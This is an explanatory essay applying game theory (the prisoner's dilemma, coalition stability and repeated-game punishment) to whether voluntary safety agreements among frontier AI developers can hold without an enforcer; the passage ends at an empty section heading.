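# When voluntary safety agreements among frontier AI developers hold without an enforcer

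## What it means for a safety agreement to enforce itself

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable available. Since 2023 they have made a growing number of safety promises, first to the public and lately to one another. They have promised to test models, publish what they find, let outsiders check and, in some cases, slow down. No court or regulator enforces most of these promises. Economists have long studied agreements that lack an outside enforcer, mainly among firms that fix prices and among countries that share a sea or the atmosphere. They call an agreement self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a breach.

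*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of the leading companies, warned that automated AI research could outpace anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means letting AI capability grow only as fast as safety work advances, as opposed to racing, which means developing at full speed.

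More than 1,200 people signed the statement within a day or so, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. The post also includes a count that puts the signers at about 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and notes xAI's absence. The statement is therefore good evidence of what many senior people believe about their situation, but weaker evidence of what their employers would do.

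### Two firms and one table

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers show how well each firm does, counting both profit and the risk of disaster. A's number comes first in each cell.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both firms pace, they split the market at a tolerable risk and get 3 each. If both race, they split it at a much higher risk and get 1 each. If only one races, it takes the lead and most of the customers and gets 5, while its rival gives up its place at the frontier, still lives with the danger, and gets 0. Nobody has measured these numbers, but only their order matters for a single round. Barrett (1995) made this point about a similar table for two polluting countries in *The economics of international agreements*.

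If A expects B to pace, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A does better by racing either way, and B reasons identically, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that name to the developers' situation that same July.

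The outcome in which both firms race is also a Nash equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states might accept a moratorium on superintelligence, describes a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no player can benefit by changing its own strategy alone. No other outcome in the table qualifies. When both firms pace, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. When only one paces, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too.

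Talking beforehand does not help, because promises do not change the payoffs. Suppose A and B promise each other to pace. If A expects B to keep its promise, A gets 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If A expects B to break its promise, A gets 1 by breaking its own and 0 by keeping it.

The trouble comes from how each firm's choice affects the other. When A switches from pacing to racing while B paces, A gains 2 and B loses 3. If B is already racing, A gains 1 and B loses 4. Economists call a harm or benefit to someone other than the chooser an externality. Here, B's loss is partly commercial and partly danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes both in an economic model where AI labs compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys every lab's stake.

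Safety, by contrast, is a public good. It benefits everybody, whether or not they contributed to it, so a firm can free-ride on the safety that others provide. The lone racer's 5 is a free-rider's payoff. Barrett's report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization distinguishes one-way externalities from reciprocal ones, where the injured party can respond in kind. Racing is reciprocal. That is harmful in a single round, but any agreement without an enforcer depends on it, because responding in kind is the only way the parties can punish a violation.

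It is less certain that AI developers face exactly the payoffs in this table. If the lone racer gets 2 instead of 5, because a reckless leader may well perish in the disaster it causes, each firm prefers to do what the other does, whether that is pacing or racing. Economists call this a coordination game. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns against confusing it with the prisoner's dilemma, because good outcomes in a coordination game can last without any enforcement. The staff statement fits both tables, since a firm that slows alone gets 0 in both.

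Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that share a risk of disaster. They find that the firms can face either a prisoner's dilemma or a milder situation, depending partly on how large the risk is. An agreement that holds in the prisoner's dilemma should also hold in the milder case.

### Agreements without a judge

The standard test comes from the economist Lester Telser. In a self-enforcing agreement each party decides for itself whether to go on. It stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing, according to Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. Present value means future gains marked down because they come later. The agreement therefore lasts while, for every party,

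gain from breaking it today ≤ expected present value of the future gains lost by breaking it.

With the numbers above, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace immediately gains 5 − 3 = 2. If the other firm then races in every later period, the violator gets 1 instead of 3 in each of them, a loss of 2 each time. If the firms play only once, the violator gains 2 and loses nothing, so no agreement to pace can enforce itself. Such an agreement can enforce itself only if the firms meet again and care enough about those later periods.

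Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes agreements in which no third party determines whether a violation took place, estimates the damage, or decides whether the breach was deliberate or accidental. The injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation.

A self-enforcing agreement offers limited protection. A developer loses nothing from a breach that nobody discovers. Two developers may also sincerely disagree about whether a model needed a particular test before release, and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. But such an agreement does not require trust or good intentions. Two firms that dislike each other can keep one for years if each still gains more by complying than by breaking it.

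A contract can make pacing the better choice whatever the other firm does, because a court can penalize a firm that breaks it. If a court would fine either firm 2.5 for racing, the payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 a firm gets when both pace. The payoff when both race falls from 1 to −1.5, which is less than the 0 a firm gets by pacing while the other races. AI developers sign many contracts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI companies, cites a press estimate that Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power came to as much as $517 billion over eleven months. A supplier can go to court over such an agreement, but no rival can yet sue Anthropic for training a model too fast.

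Regulation applies to a firm whether or not it consents. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

In a unilateral pledge, a firm promises to do something regardless of what its rivals do. In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the table's terms, Anthropic had promised to accept 0 if its rivals raced, and it withdrew the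 promise before it had to keep it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) calls this a collective action problem. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains commitments that apply only where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These conditional commitments come much closer to a self-enforcing agreement, because they make one firm's restraint depend on another's. They also depend heavily on what the firm can find out about its rivals.

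In November 2026 Anthropic unilaterally paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although the simple table predicts that no firm will do this. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out some of what a firm wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that responsible practices attract recruits, and that rivals then copy those practices to try to win the recruits back. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but both effects would raise the payoff for pacing alone above 0.

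Within a few months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026). This is an example of a norm, a practice that firms follow because others do and because people have come to expect it. It was not an agreement, since neither company had promised Anthropic anything.

### What an agreement asks for, and of whom

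How tempted firms are to cheat depends on what they have promised. Sharing information is usually the least demanding promise. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories disclose how they govern themselves, and it concedes that this costs money and invites scrutiny. But a laboratory can do this first and alone, without revealing what its models can do or slowing down. Sharing information about capabilities is riskier because a rival can use it to catch up.

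Testing and auditing require more from a firm. They take up skilled staff, may delay a release, and give outsiders a chance to find something embarrassing. The larger burden often comes afterwards, when a bad result obliges the firm to add protections. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, into effect alone and at reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will stay true at higher levels. It cites the strictest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND, which RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

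Slowing development is a bigger sacrifice for a firm than the other commitments in a safety agreement. A company that stops while its rivals carry on may fall years behind and drop out of the leading group, and *Who Can Say No?* points out that the world gains no safety in return. Even when everyone slows together, each firm still has to pay for computing power it ordered because it expected to grow. Success with easier commitments is therefore not a sign that firms will keep a promise to slow down. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does nothing to slow the race, because a lab can follow its controls and pass every audit while still choosing how much to put into research.

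The depth of an agreement is how much it makes its signatories do beyond what each would have done alone. This definition follows *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which responded to political scientists impressed by how faithfully states keep their treaties. The paper compares them to a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She counts the wrong notes at its concerts and at those of a rival district that made no cuts, finds about as few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States, likewise, may keep their treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

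Downs and colleagues also worked through an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, agree to cut them, and punish cheating by abandoning the cuts. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent, which requires a threat of permanent punishment. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but more generally, the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for keeping the agreement as the agreed cuts deepen.

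Measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what AI developers would have done without it, which is difficult. A promise to wait three months between major releases is deep for a company that releases every month but has no depth for one that releases twice a year. A promise to publish a safety framework had some depth in 2023, but it has very little now for a company that already publishes one because California requires it.

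Participation is the number of relevant firms that have signed the agreement. Those firms are signatories, and the rest are outsiders. In Gilligan's (2004) terms, a broader agreement has more members and a deeper one gets more cooperation from each. The usual worry is that broadening an agreement makes it shallower, since bringing in reluctant firms may mean asking less of everyone. Barrett, writing about the international commons, shows that countries can free-ride even after joining a treaty. Every country with a stake may sign, and each may still contribute too little, because the negotiators set the terms low enough for everyone to accept. A safety agreement signed by every frontier developer could have the same defect.

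### Why economists look to cartels and treaties

Few agreements among AI developers are old enough to have a track record, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Cartels and environmental treaties are good sources because both have had to operate without an enforcer.

In a cartel, competing firms agree to limit production to keep the price up. Each member would gain by quietly selling more at the high price, just as a developer may be tempted to race ahead while the others hold back. In many countries the cartel agreement is itself illegal, so members cannot sue one that cheats. Developers who agree to hold back capability are in a closely similar position. The large difference is that a safety agreement is supposed to protect customers and everyone else, whereas a cartel makes its customers pay more for less. Customers may still be worse off in some ways under a safety agreement,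 through slower improvement or weaker competition, and the signatories' stated motives may not protect them under antitrust law.

Countries that sign an environmental treaty are in a similar position because there is no authority above them. Barrett's 1995 report observes that an injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses. The offender can also withdraw. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

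Treaties bind states, though, and AI developers are companies. A company that abandons a safety agreement still answers to the government of the country where it operates, which could turn the broken promise into a legal duty. Developers in a single country therefore lack an enforcer under current law, but a legislature can change that. No legislature has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so the comparison with treaties fits agreements between them much better.

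## Why only a few firms join a demanding agreement

If there are only two developers, an agreement to pace development has to include both, but with five or ten, some can sign while the rest free-ride. In the simplest model economists use, three firms sign, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

### When a member wants to leave

The usual test of whether a group of signatories will hold together comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied an industry of firms with identical costs, where some form a cartel and set the price, and the others sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders get the cartel's high price without holding back any output, so they always earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same difficulty with mergers in 1950, writing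 that the promoter gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

It might seem to follow that every member will leave. d'Aspremont and colleagues showed that it does not, because a departure pushes the price down. A member thinking of leaving should compare its present profit with what an outsider earns when the cartel is one firm smaller. That gives two conditions for an agreement with k signatories:

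- Internal stability: a signatory's payoff with k signatories ≥ an outsider's payoff with k − 1.
- External stability: an outsider's payoff with k signatories ≥ a signatory's payoff with k + 1.

An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. At least one stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which is stable if no outsider wants to join. If one does, it joins, and nobody wants to leave the larger cartel because leaving would undo a move that was worth making. This step repeats until no outsider wants to join or there are none left.

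The proof does not determine the size of the stable cartel. In the one example d'Aspremont and colleagues worked through, the cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms.

### Three signatories, whatever the size of the industry

Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties. The version below comes from his report for the FAO, with AI developers in place of countries, and is simple enough to work through by hand.

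Suppose there are n identical frontier developers. Each chooses how much effort, q, to put into safety, and effort includes slowing down as well as testing. Every unit of effort by any firm lowers the shared danger and so gives every firm a benefit b. Effort gets steadily more expensive, so that q units cost a firm cq²/2 and one further unit costs about cq. If Q is the total effort of all the firms, each firm's payoff is

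bQ − cq²/2.

A firm outside the agreement counts only its own benefit. It adds effort until the cost of the next unit, cq, equals the benefit it gets from that unit, b, so it chooses q = b/c.

The signatories choose the effort that maximises their combined payoff. One more unit of effort from any of them is worth b to each of the k signatories, so each raises its effort q until the marginal cost, cq, equals the combined benefit, kb. Each signatory's effort is therefore kb/c, which rises when a firm joins and falls when one leaves.

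Now set b and c to 1, which changes the units and nothing else. An outsider does 1 unit of effort and a signatory does k. Suppose one of the k signatories leaves:

- It cuts its effort from k to 1, which saves k²/2 − 1/2, or (k − 1)(k + 1)/2.
- Its own cut removes k − 1 units of safety effort. The k − 1 firms that remain each cut back by one unit, which removes another k − 1. The leaver therefore loses a benefit of 2(k − 1).

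Staying pays if the saving is no larger than the loss:

(k − 1)(k + 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), which rearranges to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

A signatory does at least as well by staying as by leaving when the number of signatories, k, is 1, 2 or 3, but not when it is larger. The size of the industry doesn't affect this result, because outsiders do the same amount whether or not a signatory leaves. At exactly three, a signatory is indifferent between staying and leaving. By the usual convention, an indifferent firm signs, so the stable number of signatories is three.

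Each additional signatory increases what the agreement requires of all the others. A firm's saving from leaving grows roughly with the square of the number of signatories, k, while the safety lost when it leaves grows only in proportion to k. Once there are four signatories, the saving is large enough to make leaving worthwhile.

With five developers, the payoffs are these:

| Signatories | Effort by each signatory | Payoff to a signatory | Payoff to an outsider | Total payoff |
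|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | – | 62.5 |

If all five firms sign, each gets 12.5, but a firm that leaves gets 16.5. If four sign, each gets 9, but a firm that leaves gets 10.5. If three sign, each gets 6.5 and would get the same after leaving, so the three-firm agreement is stable. It raises the total payoff for all five firms from 22.5 with no agreement to 40.5. That gain of 18 is 45 percent of the 40 they would gain if all five signed.

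The model doesn't determine which three firms sign. Each would much rather be one of the two outsiders, who get 10.5. Barrett concedes in the FAO report that it is not obvious how identical parties would reach this outcome, and suggests that differences between real parties help, since some gain more from joining than others. An AI developer that waits for its rivals to commit first may be doing so because it would rather be an outsider.

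### How many developers are there?

Three signatories add 6(n − 2) to the total payoff, and full participation would add n(n − 1)²/2. The share of the possible gain that a three-firm agreement captures is therefore 12(n − 2) / n(n − 1)², which falls quickly:

| Developers | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 3% |

Barrett's own example has ten countries. The total is 38,000 without a treaty, 57,200 with three signatories and 200,000 with all ten, so three signatories again achieve about 12 percent of the gain from full participation.

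This matters for AI because few companies are at the frontier, though how few depends on which ones count. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind count, an agreement with three signatories includes everyone. If Meta and xAI count too, the same agreement captures 45 percent of the gains from full cooperation. Including a few Chinese developers could bring the number of companies close to ten. The model therefore predicts much less bleak results for a handful of companies than for the world's governments, for which Barrett designed it. FAO explains that when many parties share a problem, each is responsible for a small part of it, so the others have little reason to react when one leaves. When there are only a few parties, the others do react, and the one that left feels the effect.

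The figure of three signatories is less reliable because it depends on the formulas chosen for benefits and costs. The FAO report compares four pairs of formulas. One pair gives three signatories, another gives two, and a third gives none. The fourth can give any number from none to everyone, depending on the values used. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas like these. The tradeoff between a saving that grows fast and a loss that grows slowly is a sounder basis for reasoning about AI than any particular number of signatories.

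### What the argument takes for granted

The result that at most three firms sign depends on several assumptions, most of which economists have tried relaxing. It assumes that the firms are identical and can form only one agreement, and that the signatories choose the effort that maximises their joint payoff. A firm that leaves expects the others to stay together and adjust their effort. The benefit of safety rises smoothly with effort, and the firms decide only once, so they cannot punish anyone later.

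A modest agreement may do more good than an ambitious one because more firms join, even though each signatory does less. Signatories that maximise their joint payoff promise a great deal, and the size of the promise drives firms out. Suppose instead that the five developers in the table agree that each signatory will do half of what would be jointly best. If all five sign, each does 2.5 units and gets about 9.4. If one leaves, the other four drop to 2 units each and the leaver gets 8.5, so no firm gains by leaving. The five firms' payoffs total 46.9, compared with 40.5 when only three sign and do all that is jointly best. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) describes earlier studies in which treaty members settle on the median or the smallest cut that anyone proposes. Those agreements can attract more members because they also ask less of each one.

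The result also depends heavily on what a firm expects the others to do if it leaves. If they would carry on exactly as before, the firm loses only the safety that came from its own effort, and no agreement of any size is stable. If they would abandon the agreement, a firm that left the five-firm agreement would get 4.5 instead of 12.5, so everyone would stay. Barrett's assumption lies between these cases, and Finus and McGinty note that it is the mildest punishment in which the remaining members still act in their joint interest.

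Some real treaties use the threat of complete collapse to deter violations. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, if the parties could not settle a violation, any of the four signatories could give notice, and the whole agreement would end nine months later, according to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*. The report counts that treaty as a success. But such a threat works only if the other parties are willing to carry it out. In the five-firm table, the four remaining developers get 9 each if they keep the agreement and 4.5 each if they abandon it, so a firm thinking of leaving could reasonably bet that they would keep it. The theory of repeated games, which Barrett also studied, addresses whether firms that deal with each other repeatedly can make such threats believable.

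A developer might instead consider how the others would respond if it left. Suppose one of the five developers leaves, hoping for 16.5. The remaining four are not a stable group, because another of them can raise its payoff from 9 to 10.5 by leaving too. The last three then stay. The first developer to leave ends up with 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gave up. If it foresees this, it doesn't leave, and the five-firm agreement holds. By the same reasoning, an agreement among eight of ten firms can hold, and it would capture 76 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent for an agreement among three.

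Economists call firms that reason this way farsighted. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) summarises work by Ecchia and Mariotti, who found that farsightedness makes larger coalitions more likely. *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2005) reports that stable coalitions can be either large or small. The five-firm example is consistent with this, since three signatories are also stable there.

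This is probably the most hopeful objection for AI, since a handful of well-advised companies will probably think a few moves ahead. But it is fragile, because the original leaver gets its 16.5 until the next firm leaves, and that may be enough to justify leaving in an industry where a few months' lead is valuable. The arithmetic also depends on the tie at three, where indifferent firms are assumed to stay. If they left, the largest stable agreement among the five would have four members.

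Firms could also form more than one agreement. Osmani and Tol extended Barrett's model to two agreements and found that two work far better than one when there are few countries and the environmental damage is high. According to a VoxEU column on that research, the number of players matters because a second small group takes in most of the remaining players when there are few, but changes little when there are many. In the simple model with five developers, an agreement of three and another of two can both be stable, and together they capture about 63 percent of the gain, compared with 45 percent for a single agreement. With ten developers, two agreements of three capture only 24 percent. Separate American and Chinese agreements would therefore be worth having even if no single agreement could cover both.

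The assumption that benefits rise smoothly with safety effort may be the one that fits AI least well. If safety effort achieves little until it passes some threshold, one firm's departure can eliminate nearly all the benefit for everyone, so a firm has much more reason to stay.

### Firms that differ

Frontier developers are obviously not identical. For a long time economists thought that differences made things worse. Finus and McGinty give a condition that shows when this is so. Let b<sub>i</sub> be the benefit that firm i gets from a unit of anyone's effort, and let c<sub>i</sub> measure how steeply its own costs rise. Firm i stays in the agreement if

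2c<sub>i</sub> × (sum of 1/c<sub>j</sub> over the other signatories) ≥ (sum of b<sub>j</sub> over the other signatories ÷ b<sub>i</sub>)².

With identical firms this becomes 2(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)², so again at most three firms can sign. If only the costs differ, the signatories maximise their joint payoff by giving most of the work to the firm with the lowest costs, and that firm leaves. If only the benefits differ, the firm that cares least about safety leaves, because its work mainly benefits the others. In either case fewer than three firms sign, unless three of them happen to have the same costs and benefits.

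A large agreement can hold without payments between firms if the firms that care most about safety can also provide it cheaply. Finus and McGinty show that even full participation can be stable, and that the gains can be very large.

Firms must differ a lot before all of them will sign, though. Consider four developers, one of which cares more about safety than the other three and can provide it at lower cost. If the other three are identical, then under the condition all four sign only if the exceptional firm values safety at least 12 times as much as each of them does. At that minimum, its costs must also rise exactly 1/96 as fast as theirs. Full participation then raises the total payoff by only about 7 percent, because the exceptional firm would have provided most of the safety anyway. Full participation among four identical firms would raise the total payoff by 129 percent, but it would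 not last.

Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, similarly found that large coalitions are possible when countries differ in both respects, but only by including countries that hardly contribute. They conclude that without payments between members, a small coalition of countries that matter is always better than a large one of countries that do not. *International Environmental Agreements* (2018) is more pessimistic. It finds that with two types of country, differences do not enlarge the stable coalition and can break up one that would have been stable among identical countries.

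Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, found that countries facing heavy environmental damage can pay others to join an agreement, and that these payments buy more cooperation when damages differ more between countries. If countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, payments buy very little cooperation.

Nobody has measured how much AI developers differ. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing its place, but it may not be the company that worries most. Differences of twelve to one seem unlikely among firms that hire from the same pool of people and sell similar products. Without payments, differences among developers are more likely to shrink an agreement than to enlarge it.

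### The dispute over Barrett's larger coalitions

Barrett's best-known result comes from a more complicated model in his 1994 paper. In that model, each extra unit of pollution cut is worth less than the one before, and the signatories choose their effort first, knowing how the outsiders will respond. A stable treaty could include anywhere from two countries to all of them, depending on the values he chose. But large treaties were stable only where full cooperation would have gained little over no cooperation, which economists call the paradox of cooperation.

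Osmani and Tol give an example with ten countries, five of which sign a treaty. The total payoff is 7,255 without a treaty, 7,279 when five countries sign and 7,377 when all ten do. The five-country treaty therefore achieves about a fifth of the possible gain, but even full participation would raise the total payoff by less than 2 percent.

In the example, each country makes 8.6 units of cuts without a treaty. If only two sign, each of them cuts 3.3 units while each outsider cuts 9.7. Because the signatories move first, they can do less and leave the outsiders to make up most of the difference. Total cuts end up slightly lower than with no treaty. A small coalition that moves first may therefore shift work onto others instead of leading the way. AI developers who signed a safety agreement seem unlikely to behave this way in public, but they have an incentive to do so whenever outsiders would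 respond to a shortfall by doing more.

Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, point out that Barrett's simulations wrongly allowed emissions to fall below zero, so a country could cut more pollution than it produced. The equivalent for a developer would be to slow down past a standstill. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the model exactly instead of simulating it. With more than four countries, they found a single stable treaty with two, three or four signatories, which leaves those signatories almost as badly off as they could be under a treaty of any size.

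That limit of four applies only when no country's emissions have reached zero. Rubio and Ulph found that larger coalitions can be stable at a corner solution, where at least one country has reached zero and cannot cut any further. The disagreement about coalition size therefore comes down to whether any country has reached that point.

None of this showed that large treaties can gain much. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, explain why. When cutting pollution is cheap, outsiders respond strongly to what the signatories do, which strengthens the signatories' position as first movers and lets a large coalition form. But each country would then have made the cuts alone, so the treaty adds little. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, have since derived both the membership of stable treaties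 and the gains from them analytically, where most earlier papers had relied on simulations.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had many members and strict obligations, but FAO argues that it still fits the theory. A US government study in 1988 put the American benefit from taking part at $3,575 billion and the cost at $21 billion. It also estimated that the United States would have gained $1,373 billion by doing the same thing alone. The United States therefore had little need of a treaty, so for it the protocol may have had little depth.

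### Losing customers to outsiders

A country that cuts its emissions loses money, but it does not usually lose international standing to a country that keeps polluting. These models therefore do not account for the customers a developer may lose if it slows down and its rivals do not.

Suppose that in the simple model each unit of safety effort also costs a firm 0.5 in lost business, which its rivals pick up in equal shares. With five developers, three of them signatories, each outsider does half a unit of effort instead of one. Each signatory does 2.75 units instead of 3, because the signatories count only the business lost to the two outsiders. Total effort falls from 11 units to 9.25.

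The stable number of signatories is still three when signatories lose business gradually. They decide how much to promise, and they promise less because they expect to lose sales. This removes the extra temptation to leave.

The outcome is worse if a firm that falls slightly behind loses many customers at once, for example because they move to whichever model is best. Suppose each signatory loses a fixed 0.2 whenever any rival stays outside the agreement. A signatory in the three-firm agreement then gets 6.3 but could get at least 6.5 by leaving. The agreement shrinks to two firms and achieves about 18 percent of the possible gain, down from 45 percent. If the fixed loss is greater than 0.5, even two firms do better without an agreement.

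Even in an industry with only three developers, an agreement that all three sign may not last. Each is indifferent between staying and leaving, so if leaving also wins a firm customers from the other two, it prefers to leave. If those two keep an agreement between themselves, they achieve half of the gain possible with all three.

AI companies probably face some of both kinds of loss. Those with long contracts and settled customers can fall a little behind without much harm, while those that compete mainly on having the best AI system have more to lose. A disaster severe enough to end every firm's profits would also wipe out whatever a leaver had gained, which weakens the incentive to leave. But the model holds the number of developers fixed, and customers dissatisfied with the slower firms may attract new ones, which would make the agreement harder to sustain.

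## Punishing a defector when firms deal with each other repeatedly

The models of coalition size assume that firms decide only once, so the others have no later chance to respond to a firm that breaks its word. AI developers decide again with every new AI model. If a firm races this year, its rivals may race next year in response, and that prospect may be enough to keep it from racing.

### How patient the firms have to be

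In the two-firm table, each firm gets 3 when both pace and 1 when both race, and a firm that races alone gets 5. Suppose the firms play this game every period, with no known end, and both use a trigger strategy, in which each firm paces until it sees the other race and then races in every later period.

Let δ be a firm's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every period, which is worth

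3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A firm that breaks the agreement gets 5 at once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Two firms can therefore sustain pacing if each values a dollar next period at 50 cents or more today.

The same steps work for other payoffs:

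δ ≥ (cheating payoff − cooperating payoff) / (cheating payoff − punishment payoff).

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies this condition to companies and states that are developing artificial general intelligence. His proof also contains a stricter condition, which is correct if punishment lasts one period. With the numbers in the table, a firm that cheats would gain 2 now and lose 2 next period, so no discount factor below 1 would deter cheating. If punishment lasts two periods, the firms need a discount factor of about 0.62. If it lasts three, they need about 0.54, which is close to the 0.5 that permanent punishment requires.

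Economists usually teach the condition with a price cartel. Suppose n firms with identical costs share a monopoly profit M equally, so each gets M/n per period. A firm that cheats can undercut the others slightly and take all of M once, after which price competition drives everyone's profit to zero. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is worth (M/n)/(1 − δ), which is at least M when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. This threshold rises with n because each extra member reduces every firm's share but leaves the payoff from cheating at M. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9.

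An AI developer that cheats probably wouldn't take the whole market, since some customers have long contracts or dislike switching. The cartel formula therefore overstates the temptation to cheat in an ordinary year. It is more accurate if most customers switch quickly to the best model.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, and Young credits the version he uses to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986). It applies when the same players repeat a game without a known end and can see what the others have done. Each player has a floor, which is the payoff it can secure whatever the others do. In the two-firm table the floor is 1, because a firm can always get at least that much by racing. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs above those floors can last as an equilibrium.

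Permanent pacing is one such equilibrium. In another, A always paces while B races every other period, so A's payoff averages 1.5 and B's averages 4. A accepts this because if it refuses, both firms race and A gets 1. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the firms are, because neither gains by pacing alone.

The theorem therefore shows that patient developers could sustain an agreement to pace development, but it gives no reason to expect that they will or that the terms will be fair. It also doesn't supply the discount factor, which may be the hardest number to justify in AI.

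### When the future is short

Interest rates alone would give most large companies an annual discount factor of 0.9 or higher. But a firm also has to consider whether anyone will still be able to punish it in the next period. One developer might gain so large a lead that the others can neither catch up nor hurt it.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance in each period that somebody gains such a lead, and that what happens afterwards doesn't depend on who kept the agreement. Next period's payoff then counts only half the time, so a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below the 0.5 the two firms need, so cooperation fails. Two firms could tolerate a chance of up to 44 percent, a five-firm price cartel only 11 percent, and a ten-firm cartel none.

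The situation may be worse than that, because racing alone is a good way to get a decisive lead. Let q be the chance that a cheating firm escapes punishment and keeps getting 5 in every period. With the payoffs in the table, the firms can sustain pacing only if δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. If q is 50 percent, δ would have to reach 1, so no amount of patience is enough.

An agreement also fails if both firms know when their dealings will end. If the tenth period is the last, both race in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since both will race in the tenth period whatever happens in the ninth, a breach in the ninth goes unpunished too, so both race then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. Developers who agreed on roughly when automated AI research would settle the race would be in a similar position. Disagreement about timelines may help, since it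 keeps the end uncertain.

These percentages depend on the length of a period, which is the time a defector has before the others respond, including any detection lag. A discount factor of 0.45 per year is about 0.82 per quarter, so the same two firms could sustain pacing if they detected and responded to a breach within three months. A catastrophe could also cut the future short, but it changes the payoff from racing too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing.

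### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

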